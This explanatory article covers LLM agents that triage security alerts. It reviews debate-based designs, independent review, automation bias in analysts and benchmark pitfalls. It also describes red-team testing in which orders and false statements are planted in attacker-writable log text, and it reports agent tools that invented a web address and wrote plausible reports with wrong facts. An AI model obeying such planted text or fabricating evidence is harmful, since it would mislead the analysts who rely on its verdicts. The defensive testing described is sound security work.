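In one example, an account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, because the logins came too quickly for a person. The Adversary pointed out that all seven had succeeded from one internal address and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

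On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958 and missed 7 of the 225 attacks, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, and only 12 of those were harmless. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, roughly the same as Chain-of-Verification. AIDA made about twice as many tool calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

### How much the debate contributes

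Most of the improvement in these results came before the models began to debate. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, all of them harmless ones that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. On every attack, the final verdict matched the Strategist's proposal, so the Adversary and Judge corrected none of the Strategist's seven misses.

What the review did was reduce false alarms from 43 to 12. Without it, F1 would have been about 0.90.

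Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles from AIDA and tested each version on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Version | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
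| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Removing the Judge lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.895, a statistically significant difference. The Adversary then made the final decision, and it escalated too much. A model told to look for faults may be a useful critic but a poor judge. Removing only the Adversary, or removing both, made no significant difference.

F1 also treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, but in triage the relative harm of the two matters. The version without an Adversary missed two fewer attacks than the full system, raised three more false alarms, and used less than half the tokens. It would be better for any team that considers a missed attack more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. However, the counts are so small that chance could easily reverse the order.

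The Strategist alone scored 0.917, while the best of the five earlier designs scored 0.744. These scores come from different samples, and Tsegai and colleagues don't report how the earlier designs did on the 300 alerts. However, the full system scored almost the same on both samples, so the smaller sample was probably not much easier. On these figures, roughly four-fifths of AIDA's gain over Direct-Prompt came from how it gathers and interprets evidence.

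It isn't clear which part of the evidence handling helped most, because every version tested included all the parts. The Executor labels empty and failed searches differently, and the Strategist has to cite the records it relies on. The Strategist is also told in its prompt that a wrong dismissal is worse than a wrong escalation, and is advised to try other queries after an empty result.

The debate can still be worth its cost. At the average price per token in the main test, the Adversary and Judge added about 9 cents per alert, or roughly $3.50 for each false alarm they prevented. Paying an analyst to investigate a false alarm would usually cost more. A team that mainly wants to miss fewer attacks should improve the evidence handling first.

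### A narrow set of attacks

ALERT-BENCH contains little variety. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from automated scans of a web server for hidden directories or weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have scored 0.989, higher than AIDA.

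Nobody could have known to write that program without seeing the answers, and it would do badly on a network where harmless visitors also trigger the rules. But the program shows that a high score on this sample doesn't require a good investigation. AIDA caught one of the five attack alerts that weren't web scans.

AIDA's instructions also suited the sample. According to the Strategist's prompt, the alert text is often the only sign of an attack in a scan. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording and describe no similar tuning for the five earlier designs.

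In a second recording, the attackers also cracked passwords and stole data. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. It missed the remaining alert because the Strategist searched for a web path that appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. All three model roles accepted this as enough. A reviewer who sees only the ledger may not notice that a search was too narrow.

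The choice of model mattered more than the debate. With openly available models in all three roles, AIDA's F1 on the 300 alerts ranged from 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B, a model of similar size. Gemma 4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless. In further rounds of debate, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 wrong verdicts but changed 33 correct ones to incorrect.

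The five earlier designs ran only on GPT-4.1, which is now well over a year old. Newer models may review their own work better, so a team should test self-review on its own model before relying on the Self-Refine figures.

### Fresh context or a different model

Other research supports independent review, though less strongly than AIDA's headline figures suggest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, scored an F1 of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session was clearly worse, at 21.7%.

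In an earlier version of his paper, Song claimed that review in a fresh session was clearly better than any review in the original session. He withdrew part of that claim after finding that it depended on the first of three runs and on records he could not verify.

A different model may notice different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that two reviews by the original model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from using a better model rather than a different one. A small outside model was no better than the original. Both papers are preprints by a single author.

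*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that self-review detected the most errors but also rejected 35% of correct answers. Self-review produced one useful repair for every 6.6 rejections, compared with one for every 2.3 when the reviewer came from another model family. Most of the wrong rejections did no damage, but only because the model that wrote the original answer gave it again.

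For alert triage, the cheapest sensible review is a fresh call to a capable model that receives the draft and the ledger but not the reasoning. The reviewer should have to name a contradicting record or missing evidence before rejecting anything. Seeing the exact request behind each finding, as Slack's Critic can, would also help it catch narrow searches like the one AIDA missed.

### What an analyst should see

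A person is still responsible for the final decision on an escalated case. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts in a university's security team used an agent on 108 real alerts over about three months. The agent could only read data, and it drafted a report for each case.

The first version of the agent gave its lookup results as text. Analysts hardly used it, and one repeated every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software take a screenshot of each source's page and attach it to the draft. Use rose from 1.4% of the team's alerts in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The effect of the screenshots alone is uncertain, because the researchers also changed other things in that period and analysts had used the agent on only three alerts before the screenshots arrived. It is plausible that the screenshots helped, since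 this text-only model could invent a sentence about what a database returned but could not produce an image of the page.

Analysts used the agent's evidence more often than they accepted its judgement, keeping at least part of its text in 91% of cases but agreeing with its verdict in only 67%. Of the 40 alerts the agent called uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those came from the same rule, which detects a method of making a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often do this, but the agent could not have learned it from any tool.

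They also caught an invented web address that looked just like a real result, but only because one of them asked where it came from. Linking each claim to its stored record would have revealed the problem immediately.

Nearly all of the analysts' changes made a case look less serious. Analysts deleted the recommended action in 34 cases, removed the agent's statement of uncertainty in 26, and raised its verdict in only 2. Most of these changes may have been right, but nobody independently checked the cases. The ledger should keep the original draft so a later investigator can see which doubts the analyst removed.

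An analyst therefore needs to see the stored passages the verdict is based on, the searches that failed or found nothing, and the reviewer's unresolved objections. The software can show the original log lines next to each claim, which serves the same purpose as the screenshots.

### Relying too much on the draft

People often follow automated advice even when they have evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

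Other people make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment didn't measure whether people overlook problems that the system fails to mention, which is the main risk when an agent recommends dismissal.

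The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). There is little direct evidence from security work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how confidence signals affect analysts' escalation decisions when one type of error does more harm than the other.

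Reviewers may also become less vigilant as a system proves reliable. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that analysts at first checked every suggestion from an assistant called CyberAlly by hand, and later intervened only when necessary. The paper describes this as growing trust, but the change also means that analysts would scrutinize an error less after six months than in the first week.

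*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on people that suggests two remedies. Asking people to decide before they see the advice makes them rely on it less. Explanations also help if checking them is easy compared with doing the whole task, but otherwise they can increase reliance. In alert triage, the software could show the analyst the alert and the evidence, ask for a provisional verdict, and only then reveal the agent's. This takes longer, so a team might do it only for a sample of cases and for those where a mistake would be especially serious.

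### Which cases a person should check

An analyst should see every escalated and undetermined case. Somebody also has to check some of the dismissed cases, because the agent may have dismissed real attacks.

Random checks alone find such errors slowly. AIDA dismissed 1,017 alerts, seven of which were attacks. A random sample of 50 dismissals would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of the seven.

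The team can improve on random checks by also choosing cases with known weaknesses, such as a dismissal that the reviewer challenged or one that relied on text written by an outsider. Searches that return nothing are too common to be a useful sign of weakness, since AIDA averaged more than one per alert. A better sign is that no record positively explains the activity. The random checks should continue because only they can reveal a weakness nobody has thought of.

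The person who checks a dismissal shouldn't see the agent's verdict first, and should be able to run new queries. Otherwise they can repeat the mistake in AIDA's second test, where every reviewer accepted the same incomplete evidence.

### Revising without damaging what was right

An agent that corrects its report after a review can introduce new faults. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents by giving them feedback on their reports. The agents carried out about 90% or more of most kinds of request. But when the feedback asked for a change in content, they also damaged an average of 31% of the points the report had already covered, compared with 21% for requests about layout.

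Citations also got worse. After the simple instruction to reflect on the report and revise it, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

A separate revising model helped with content but not with citations. For OpenAI's agent, it reduced the share of damaged points from 29.6% to 10.7%. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell 30.4 percentage points from the first draft, a larger drop than the 22.2 points when the agent revised its own report.

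The kind of feedback also matters. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, scored reports against lists of criteria. When GPT-4.1 was told only to reflect, it met 15.6% of the criteria it had previously failed but no longer met 14.7% of those it had passed. Feedback on gaps in the research raised three models' scores by 8 to 15 points in the first round. In the second round, GPT-4.1's score fell by 5 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose by another 4.

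The system in that study rewrote the whole report each time, which gave the model many chances to lose something. A security report consists of separate claims, so software can lock every claim the reviewer hasn't questioned and let the writer change only the others. Neither study tested locking, but it would prevent accidental changes to the locked claims. The reviewer should also send all its corrections together, because Chen and colleagues found that agents did less damage when they received several requests at once.

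New evidence can show that a locked claim is wrong. After each new record is added, the software should therefore ask the reviewer which existing claims the record affects, then unlock those claims.

### The end of the sign-in case

The reviewer in the sign-in case is a fresh model call. It receives the draft, the three sub-questions and records E1 to E5, but not the search notes. It can accept the draft, challenge a claim by citing a record, or request one more query. The question about the account's later activity is open only because E5 timed out, so the reviewer requests the same query again.

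The repeat counts as the sixth of the fifteen calls. The run had already reached its time limit, so the query uses a few minutes that the team has reserved for review. This time it succeeds:

| Record | Source and query | Outcome | What the result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E6 | Session activity, changes to mailbox rules | Complete | At 09:21 the session created a rule that forwards all the employee's mail to an outside address | Who owns that address |

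E5 stays in the ledger. A fixed rule to repeat failed queries would have found E6 without a reviewer, and a sensible team would have such a rule. The reviewer is more useful for gaps that no rule covers.

Suppose the alert template includes estimates that intruders create such a rule in 10% of takeovers and that employees do so in 0.2% of innocent sessions. E6 then multiplies the odds of a takeover by 50, from 1.5 to 75, or a probability of about 99%. Even if the browsing log captures 90% of submitted forms, E6 raises the probability from 23% to 94%.

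The software unlocks the verdict, likelihood, confidence, assumption and gaps, and leaves the statements about E1 to E4 unchanged. The new verdict is "escalate", because a forwarding rule to an outside address is evidence strong enough to satisfy the stopping rule on its own. Nobody has yet examined the page behind the link or identified the device, but the case no longer needs to wait for either.

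The case, with E6 at the top, goes to an analyst. The employee could still have created the rule herself, perhaps to read her mail at home. The analyst ends the account's open sessions and phones her to ask whether she did, because an intruder with access to her mailbox could read and answer an email.

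## Testing whether the guardrails work

The invented sign-in case shows how the guardrails fit together, but not how often they would work. To find that out, a security team has to run the agent on many cases whose answers the team already knows, then make some of those cases harder.

### Replaying recorded incidents

The team can replay logs from past attacks and quiet periods into a copy of its SIEM, much as Tsegai and colleagues did for ALERT-BENCH. They kept the answers out of the interface the agents searched, preserved the original times and machine names, and limited every search to the replayed logs.

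A company's own records need some cleaning before they can be used to test an agent. If an old ticket still contains the analyst's verdict, the agent can read the answer. Searches also have to exclude records that arrived after the agent would have finished, such as a colleague's complaint the next morning.

A benchmark's reference answers can also be wrong. ALERT-BENCH counts every alert that matches no annotated attack step as harmless, so an agent that flags an unannotated step is marked as raising a false alarm. Three of the seven alerts AIDA missed had log lines that also occur in harmless activity, identical except for the time and process number, so no agent could have distinguished the two using those lines alone.

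Some test cases should be unsolvable, for example because the logs have expired. The right verdict for these is "undetermined", so an agent that always finds an explanation will fail them.

### Removing one guardrail at a time

To see what a guardrail contributes, the team runs the full system and a version without that guardrail on the same cases. Only cases where the two versions disagree help to compare them. McNemar's test, which Tsegai and colleagues used, calculates how often two equally good versions would produce such an uneven split. Suppose only the full system is right on 9 alerts and only the reduced version is right on 2. The probability of a split at least that uneven is

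$$2 \times \frac{\binom{11}{0} + \binom{11}{1} + \binom{11}{2}}{2^{11}} = \frac{134}{2048} \approx 6.5\%$$

so chance remains a possible explanation.

A guardrail can also look useless because another one stops the same errors. When Zhang removed the approval step from Agent libOS, the permission checks still blocked every forbidden action. That result doesn't show what approval would contribute if the permission checks were faulty. The team should therefore remove some guardrails in pairs. It should run these tests in a closed environment with fake credentials, because agents under evaluation have reached real systems before.

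### Planting false evidence and breaking tools

Recorded incidents may contain no prompt injection, so the team has to add some. It can copy a recorded attack and plant text in the copy, in places where an outsider could have written. Some of the planted texts should give orders, and others should make false statements. The team then runs the agent several times on both versions and counts how often the planted text changes its verdict from "escalate" to "dismiss". Somebody who knows the defences should write some of the texts, since a fixed list only tests resistance to the texts on it.

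To simulate tool failures, the software can return timeouts, shortened results, or nothing. The error analysis by Yu and colleagues helps testers choose which failures to simulate. In 4,666 steps on BrowseComp, MiroThinker-30B wrote only 22 tool calls that the software couldn't parse. In 434 steps it used a tool for the wrong purpose, such as entering a web address into a text search, and in 392 it met a page that blocked automated visitors. Testing only malformed requests would miss most of these problems.

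The team has to record the final verdict as well as such errors, because agents often recover from them. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 72% of the model's steps contained an error, but it still answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps contained an error, but it answered just 17% of the questions correctly. BrowseComp's questions are harder, which probably explains much of the difference.

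### A measure for each guardrail

| Guardrail | What the team does | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Replays attacks and harmless alerts | Missed attacks, and the share of alerts sent to analysts |
| Tool permissions | Requests permitted and forbidden actions | Forbidden calls that ran, and permitted calls that the software refused |
| Isolation of outsiders' text | Plants orders and false statements | Orders that the agent obeyed, and verdicts that changed |
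| Evidence ledger | Checks a sample of claims by hand | Claims that their records support |
| Typed errors | Makes queries time out | Dismissals that rely on a failed query |
| Review | Plants errors in drafts | Wrong verdicts repaired, and right ones broken |
| Budget | Records every run | Cost, time, and runs that ended at the limit |

Many of these measures come in pairs because a useless system can score perfectly on one of them. For example, an agent that escalates everything misses no attacks, and software that refuses every call blocks all the forbidden ones.

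The share of correct dismissals is especially easy to misread. In the main test, 99.3% of the alerts AIDA dismissed were harmless. A program that dismissed every alert in that sample would have been right 82% of the time. If only one alert in 1,000 were an attack, the same program would be right 99.9% of the time without catching any attacks.

### What seven misses can show

AIDA caught 218 of the 225 attacks and missed 7, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. Another 225 attacks would probably produce a slightly different rate. The Wilson interval, which Tsegai and colleagues use for their rates, gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. With $n$ attacks, an observed rate $\hat{p}$, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, it is

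$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 7 misses in 225, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.5% to 6.3%. The true miss rate could therefore be twice the published 3.1%, even for attacks of the same kind.

The formula also assumes that the alerts are independent, but most of these came from web scans in one recorded attack. An agent that handles one alert from a scan correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too. The 225 alerts therefore contain less information than 225 separate attacks would, and the interval is too narrow.

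Combining different kinds of attack hides even more. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that weren't web scans, which gives an interval of 38% to 96% for the miss rate. A team should report each kind of attack separately, even when the intervals are wide. An agent would have to catch about 380 independent attacks of one kind without a miss to bring the upper end down to 1%.

### When attacks are rare

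Attacks made up 18% of the ALERT-BENCH sample. In a working security team the share is usually far smaller. Suppose AIDA kept the same error rates on 100,000 alerts that included 100 attacks:

| | ALERT-BENCH sample | 100,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 225 | 100 |
| Harmless alerts | 1,022 | 99,900 |
| Attacks caught | 218 | 97 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 12 | 1,173 |
| Escalations that are real attacks | 95% | 8% |

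The agent is no worse in the right-hand column. It has far more harmless alerts to get wrong. If $\pi$ is the share of attacks among all alerts, $s$ the share of attacks that the agent catches, and $f$ the share of harmless alerts that it escalates, then the share of escalations that are real is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is small, the result depends mostly on $f$, which AIDA's test estimated from only 12 false alarms. The Wilson interval for $f$ runs from 0.7% to 2.0%. On 99,900 harmless alerts, that means about 670 to 2,040 false alarms, so between 5% and 13% of escalations would be real. At 15 minutes each, 1,270 escalations would take analysts almost 320 hours. That is still far less work than reading all 100,000 alerts, but a team that expected 95% of its escalations to be real would be badly understaffed.

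The error rates may not hold elsewhere either. Three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the sample, and successful mail logins alone accounted for 433 of the 1,022. A company with different rules would get different harmless alerts, which could be easier or harder to clear. In the second recording, 6% of alerts were attacks. Based on the error rates from the main test, 84% of escalations there should have been real, and the actual share was 19 of 21, or 90%. This is reassuring, but 6% is still 60 times the share of attacks in the example.

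A team can measure its own false alarms by running the agent silently alongside its analysts for a few weeks. There will be too few real attacks in that time to show much about missed ones, so the team still needs replays to measure those.

### What public benchmarks leave out

A team that uses a public benchmark doesn't have to collect and label cases itself, but each benchmark covers only part of the test plan. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an agent searches for evidence. It uses 57 tables of logs collected from simulations of eight known attacks on a fictional company. Each of the 589 test questions describes one alert and asks for a fact connected with another, and the agent has to write SQL queries to find the answer.

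A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer gets 0.4 if it contains the last step before the solution, another 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. An agent that found the last three steps but not the solution would score $0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624$. Because of this partial credit, the highest average in the paper, 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5, doesn't mean that the model answered 61% of the questions correctly. The model scored 0.825 on the attack that combined mail fraud with account takeover and 0.491 on a longer intrusion. When Microsoft (2025) announced the benchmark's open release, the best prompting techniques had reached 56.3%.

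Every question in ExCyTIn-Bench assumes an attack and has an answer, so the agent never has to clear a harmless alert or say that the logs are insufficient.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives the model all the evidence at the start. The model reads either a record of what a malicious program did in a closed environment or a threat-intelligence report, then answers multiple-choice questions. An answer counts as correct only if the model selects every correct option and no wrong ones. Models from 2025 answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly, and 43% to 53% of the threat-report questions when the reports were shown as page images. The benchmark tests how well a model understands security evidence, but it can't test whether a model stops searching too early, because the model can't search.

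*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test for threat-intelligence work. It follows the three stages of an analyst's work at a large technology company: sorting articles, searching for more sources, and drafting the report. When GPT-4o worked from short descriptions, it accepted 99% of the relevant articles, but only 36% of the articles it accepted were relevant. No model identified more than 23% of the attack techniques that experts had found. At the search stage, a model checks whether each new page adds facts or technical details, but the stated criteria don't cover whether these are true, so a false forum post could raise the score.

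*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) presents FINDER, a set of 100 general research tasks with 419 checklist items. The team also sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. Five language models proposed labels, and human experts checked samples and refined the definitions. More than 39% of failures occurred during writing, often because the agent invented content that sounded professional. At least 32% occurred during retrieval, for example when the agent failed to check facts. A security team could use these 14 types to label its own agent's mistakes.

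FINDER's scores for these failures need converting before anyone relies on them. With $E$ failures in $|D|$ tasks, the score is

$$S = |D| \cos\left(\frac{E}{|D|} \cdot \frac{\pi}{2}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is now the ordinary number 3.14. The cosine barely falls at first, so the first failures cost very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 97.23 for retrieval, which sounds nearly perfect but corresponds to 15 failures in 100 tasks.

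| Test | Best published result | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | F1 of 0.958 (AIDA with GPT-4.1) | A wide range of attacks |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | 0.606 (Claude Opus 4.5) | Harmless alerts and questions without an answer |
| CyberSOCEval | 34% on malware, 53% on page images (2025 models) | Searching, stopping and tool use |
| CyberThreat-Eval | 40% precision in sorting articles (o3-mini) | False sources and a company's own logs |
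| FINDER | 50.95 for report quality (Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research) | Security questions and verdicts |
| Error analysis by Yu and colleagues | 44 of 100 reports without an error (Open Deep Research with GPT-5) | Security questions and permissions |

Newer models have superseded every model in the table and would probably score higher. The gaps in the last column come from the design of the tests, so better models won't close them. None of the six tests measures what happens when an attacker addresses the agent directly, so a team has to test that itself.

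### SherAgent in a large company

*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports how an agent performed in the security team of a major internet company. SherAgent starts from a serious alert and works backwards to find out how the attacker got in, rather than deciding whether the alert is an attack.

The model fills in prepared query templates, keeps up to three useful events from each result, and adds them to a tree that records the investigation. If a query finds nothing useful, the model widens it, for example by searching for a file's folder instead of its name. The search succeeds when the evidence meets written conditions for one of five ways an attacker can get in, such as a downloaded file or a guessed password. It fails when no branches remain.

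The company already had an investigation tool based on a language model. That tool reported high success rates, but when people audited its work in January 2026, they could confirm only 64.7%. The rest included plausible reports with wrong facts. Li and colleagues then compared the two systems on 200 selected cases, running each system three times:

| | Earlier tool | SherAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Right entry point found in 175 solvable cases | 61.1% | 92.2% |
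| False claims of success in 25 unsolvable cases | 17 to 22 | 2 to 3 |
| Same result in all three runs | 66.5% | 88.5% |
| Average time | 393 seconds | 185 seconds |
| Average cost | $0.16 | $0.10 |

The comparison on unsolvable cases favours SherAgent, because Li and colleagues chose cases that the earlier tool had wrongly reported as solved. The solvable cases were unusually hard, since 125 of 175 (71%) had missing log data, compared with 11.4% of cases overall.

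In daily use, SherAgent processed 53,849 alerts. Analysts checked ten cases a day, 980 in all, and confirmed more than 96% of the results. The success rate across all alerts may be lower. On days when an attacker repeated the same attack many times, there were more alerts and the success rate fell, but analysts still checked only ten cases, so the sample underrepresents those days. The paper's conclusion claims an improvement of 34.9 percentage points over the earlier tool. That figure appears to come from subtracting the earlier tool's 61.1% on the selected cases from SherAgent's 96% in daily use. When both tools were tested on the selected cases, the improvement was 31.1 points.

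SherAgent's failures usually came from the data. Expired logs accounted for 61.8% of failures and irrelevant entries in query results for another 33.8%. Unsupported judgements by the model caused only 3.6%. For this company, keeping logs longer would probably help more than buying a better model. Alert triage may depend less on old logs than tracing an attacker's entry, which often means looking back much further.

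The study can't provide a false-negative rate for triage, because SherAgent doesn't choose between escalating and dismissing. The model relies heavily on command lines, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put misleading text in them. They suggest removing the parts of a command that do nothing, and a team could test this defence by planting misleading text.

### When a model grades the results

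Ordinary software can compare a verdict with the hidden answer and count forbidden calls. Checking claims takes a person or a model, and a model is much cheaper. Chen and colleagues corrected their grading model's instructions over two rounds, using about 100 articles, until the model agreed with experts more than 95% of the time. If they measured that agreement on the same articles they used to correct the instructions, agreement on new articles will probably be lower.

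High agreement can also hide a grader that misses many errors. Suppose a report contains 90 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and the grader accepts all the supported claims and 5 of the others. It agrees with the experts 95% of the time but has missed half the errors. Krippendorff's alpha, which the OPPO team used to compare its human annotators, corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

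Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, alpha is about 0.64, which is much less impressive than 95%.

The grader may also give higher scores to writing like its own. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge reports from Open Deep Research, which also ran on GPT-5. GPT-5 found no error in 44 of those reports, compared with 13 from a system that ran on another company's model. The difference may be real, but a second grader from another model family would have made the result more convincing.

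Odd results need checking by hand. In CyberThreat-Eval's scores for descriptions of attackers, o3-mini and a specially trained GPT-4o differ by at most 0.001 on each of the six criteria. Two different models are very unlikely to match that closely, so the table may contain a copying error.

A security team can test its grader by giving it claims the team knows to be false and counting how many it accepts. Some of those claims should come with hostile text, because the grader reads the attacker's words too. People should also check a sample of the claims the grader accepted, since checking only the rejected ones would not reveal the errors it missed.

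### Test data the model may have seen

A model can do well on a public test because its training data contained the answers. The logs behind ALERT-BENCH and their attack annotations have been public since 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025. CyberSOCEval uses public malware samples and published threat reports. Nobody has shown that memorization raised the scores on either test, but the published results can't rule it out.

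One check is to change the names, addresses and dates throughout a test case, without changing what happened, and run the agent on it again. If the agent does clearly worse on the altered copy, it was probably remembering some of the original. The team should also block web pages that discuss a public test, because an agent could look up the answer.

Private incidents that occurred after the model's training ended are the best protection against testing it on cases it has already seen. The team can still spoil these cases by adjusting its prompts until the agent passes, so it should hide some of them from the prompt writers and use those only for the final comparison.

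### Repeating the tests after each change

The team has to run the tests again whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the tools. SherAgent found the right entry point in 92.2% of solvable cases with DeepSeek-V3.1 but only 85.1% with Kimi-K2.5. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 91.4% and took almost twice as long as V3.1. AIDA's results varied far more between models. When a provider offers dated versions of a model, the team should specify one, so that the model doesn't change without anyone noticing.

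Repeating the tests is affordable. AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert, so one run on all 1,247 alerts costs roughly $136. Testing the full system and seven versions that each lack one guardrail, three times each, would take 24 runs and cost about $3,300. Labelling the cases and checking claims by hand would probably cost more than the runs.

The team should set its limits before it sees the results, such as the maximum acceptable number of missed attacks and of escalations per day. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the new model achieves. The team should also add every real case that the agent gets wrong to the test collection, with the correct answer hidden, so that the next model is tested on it too.
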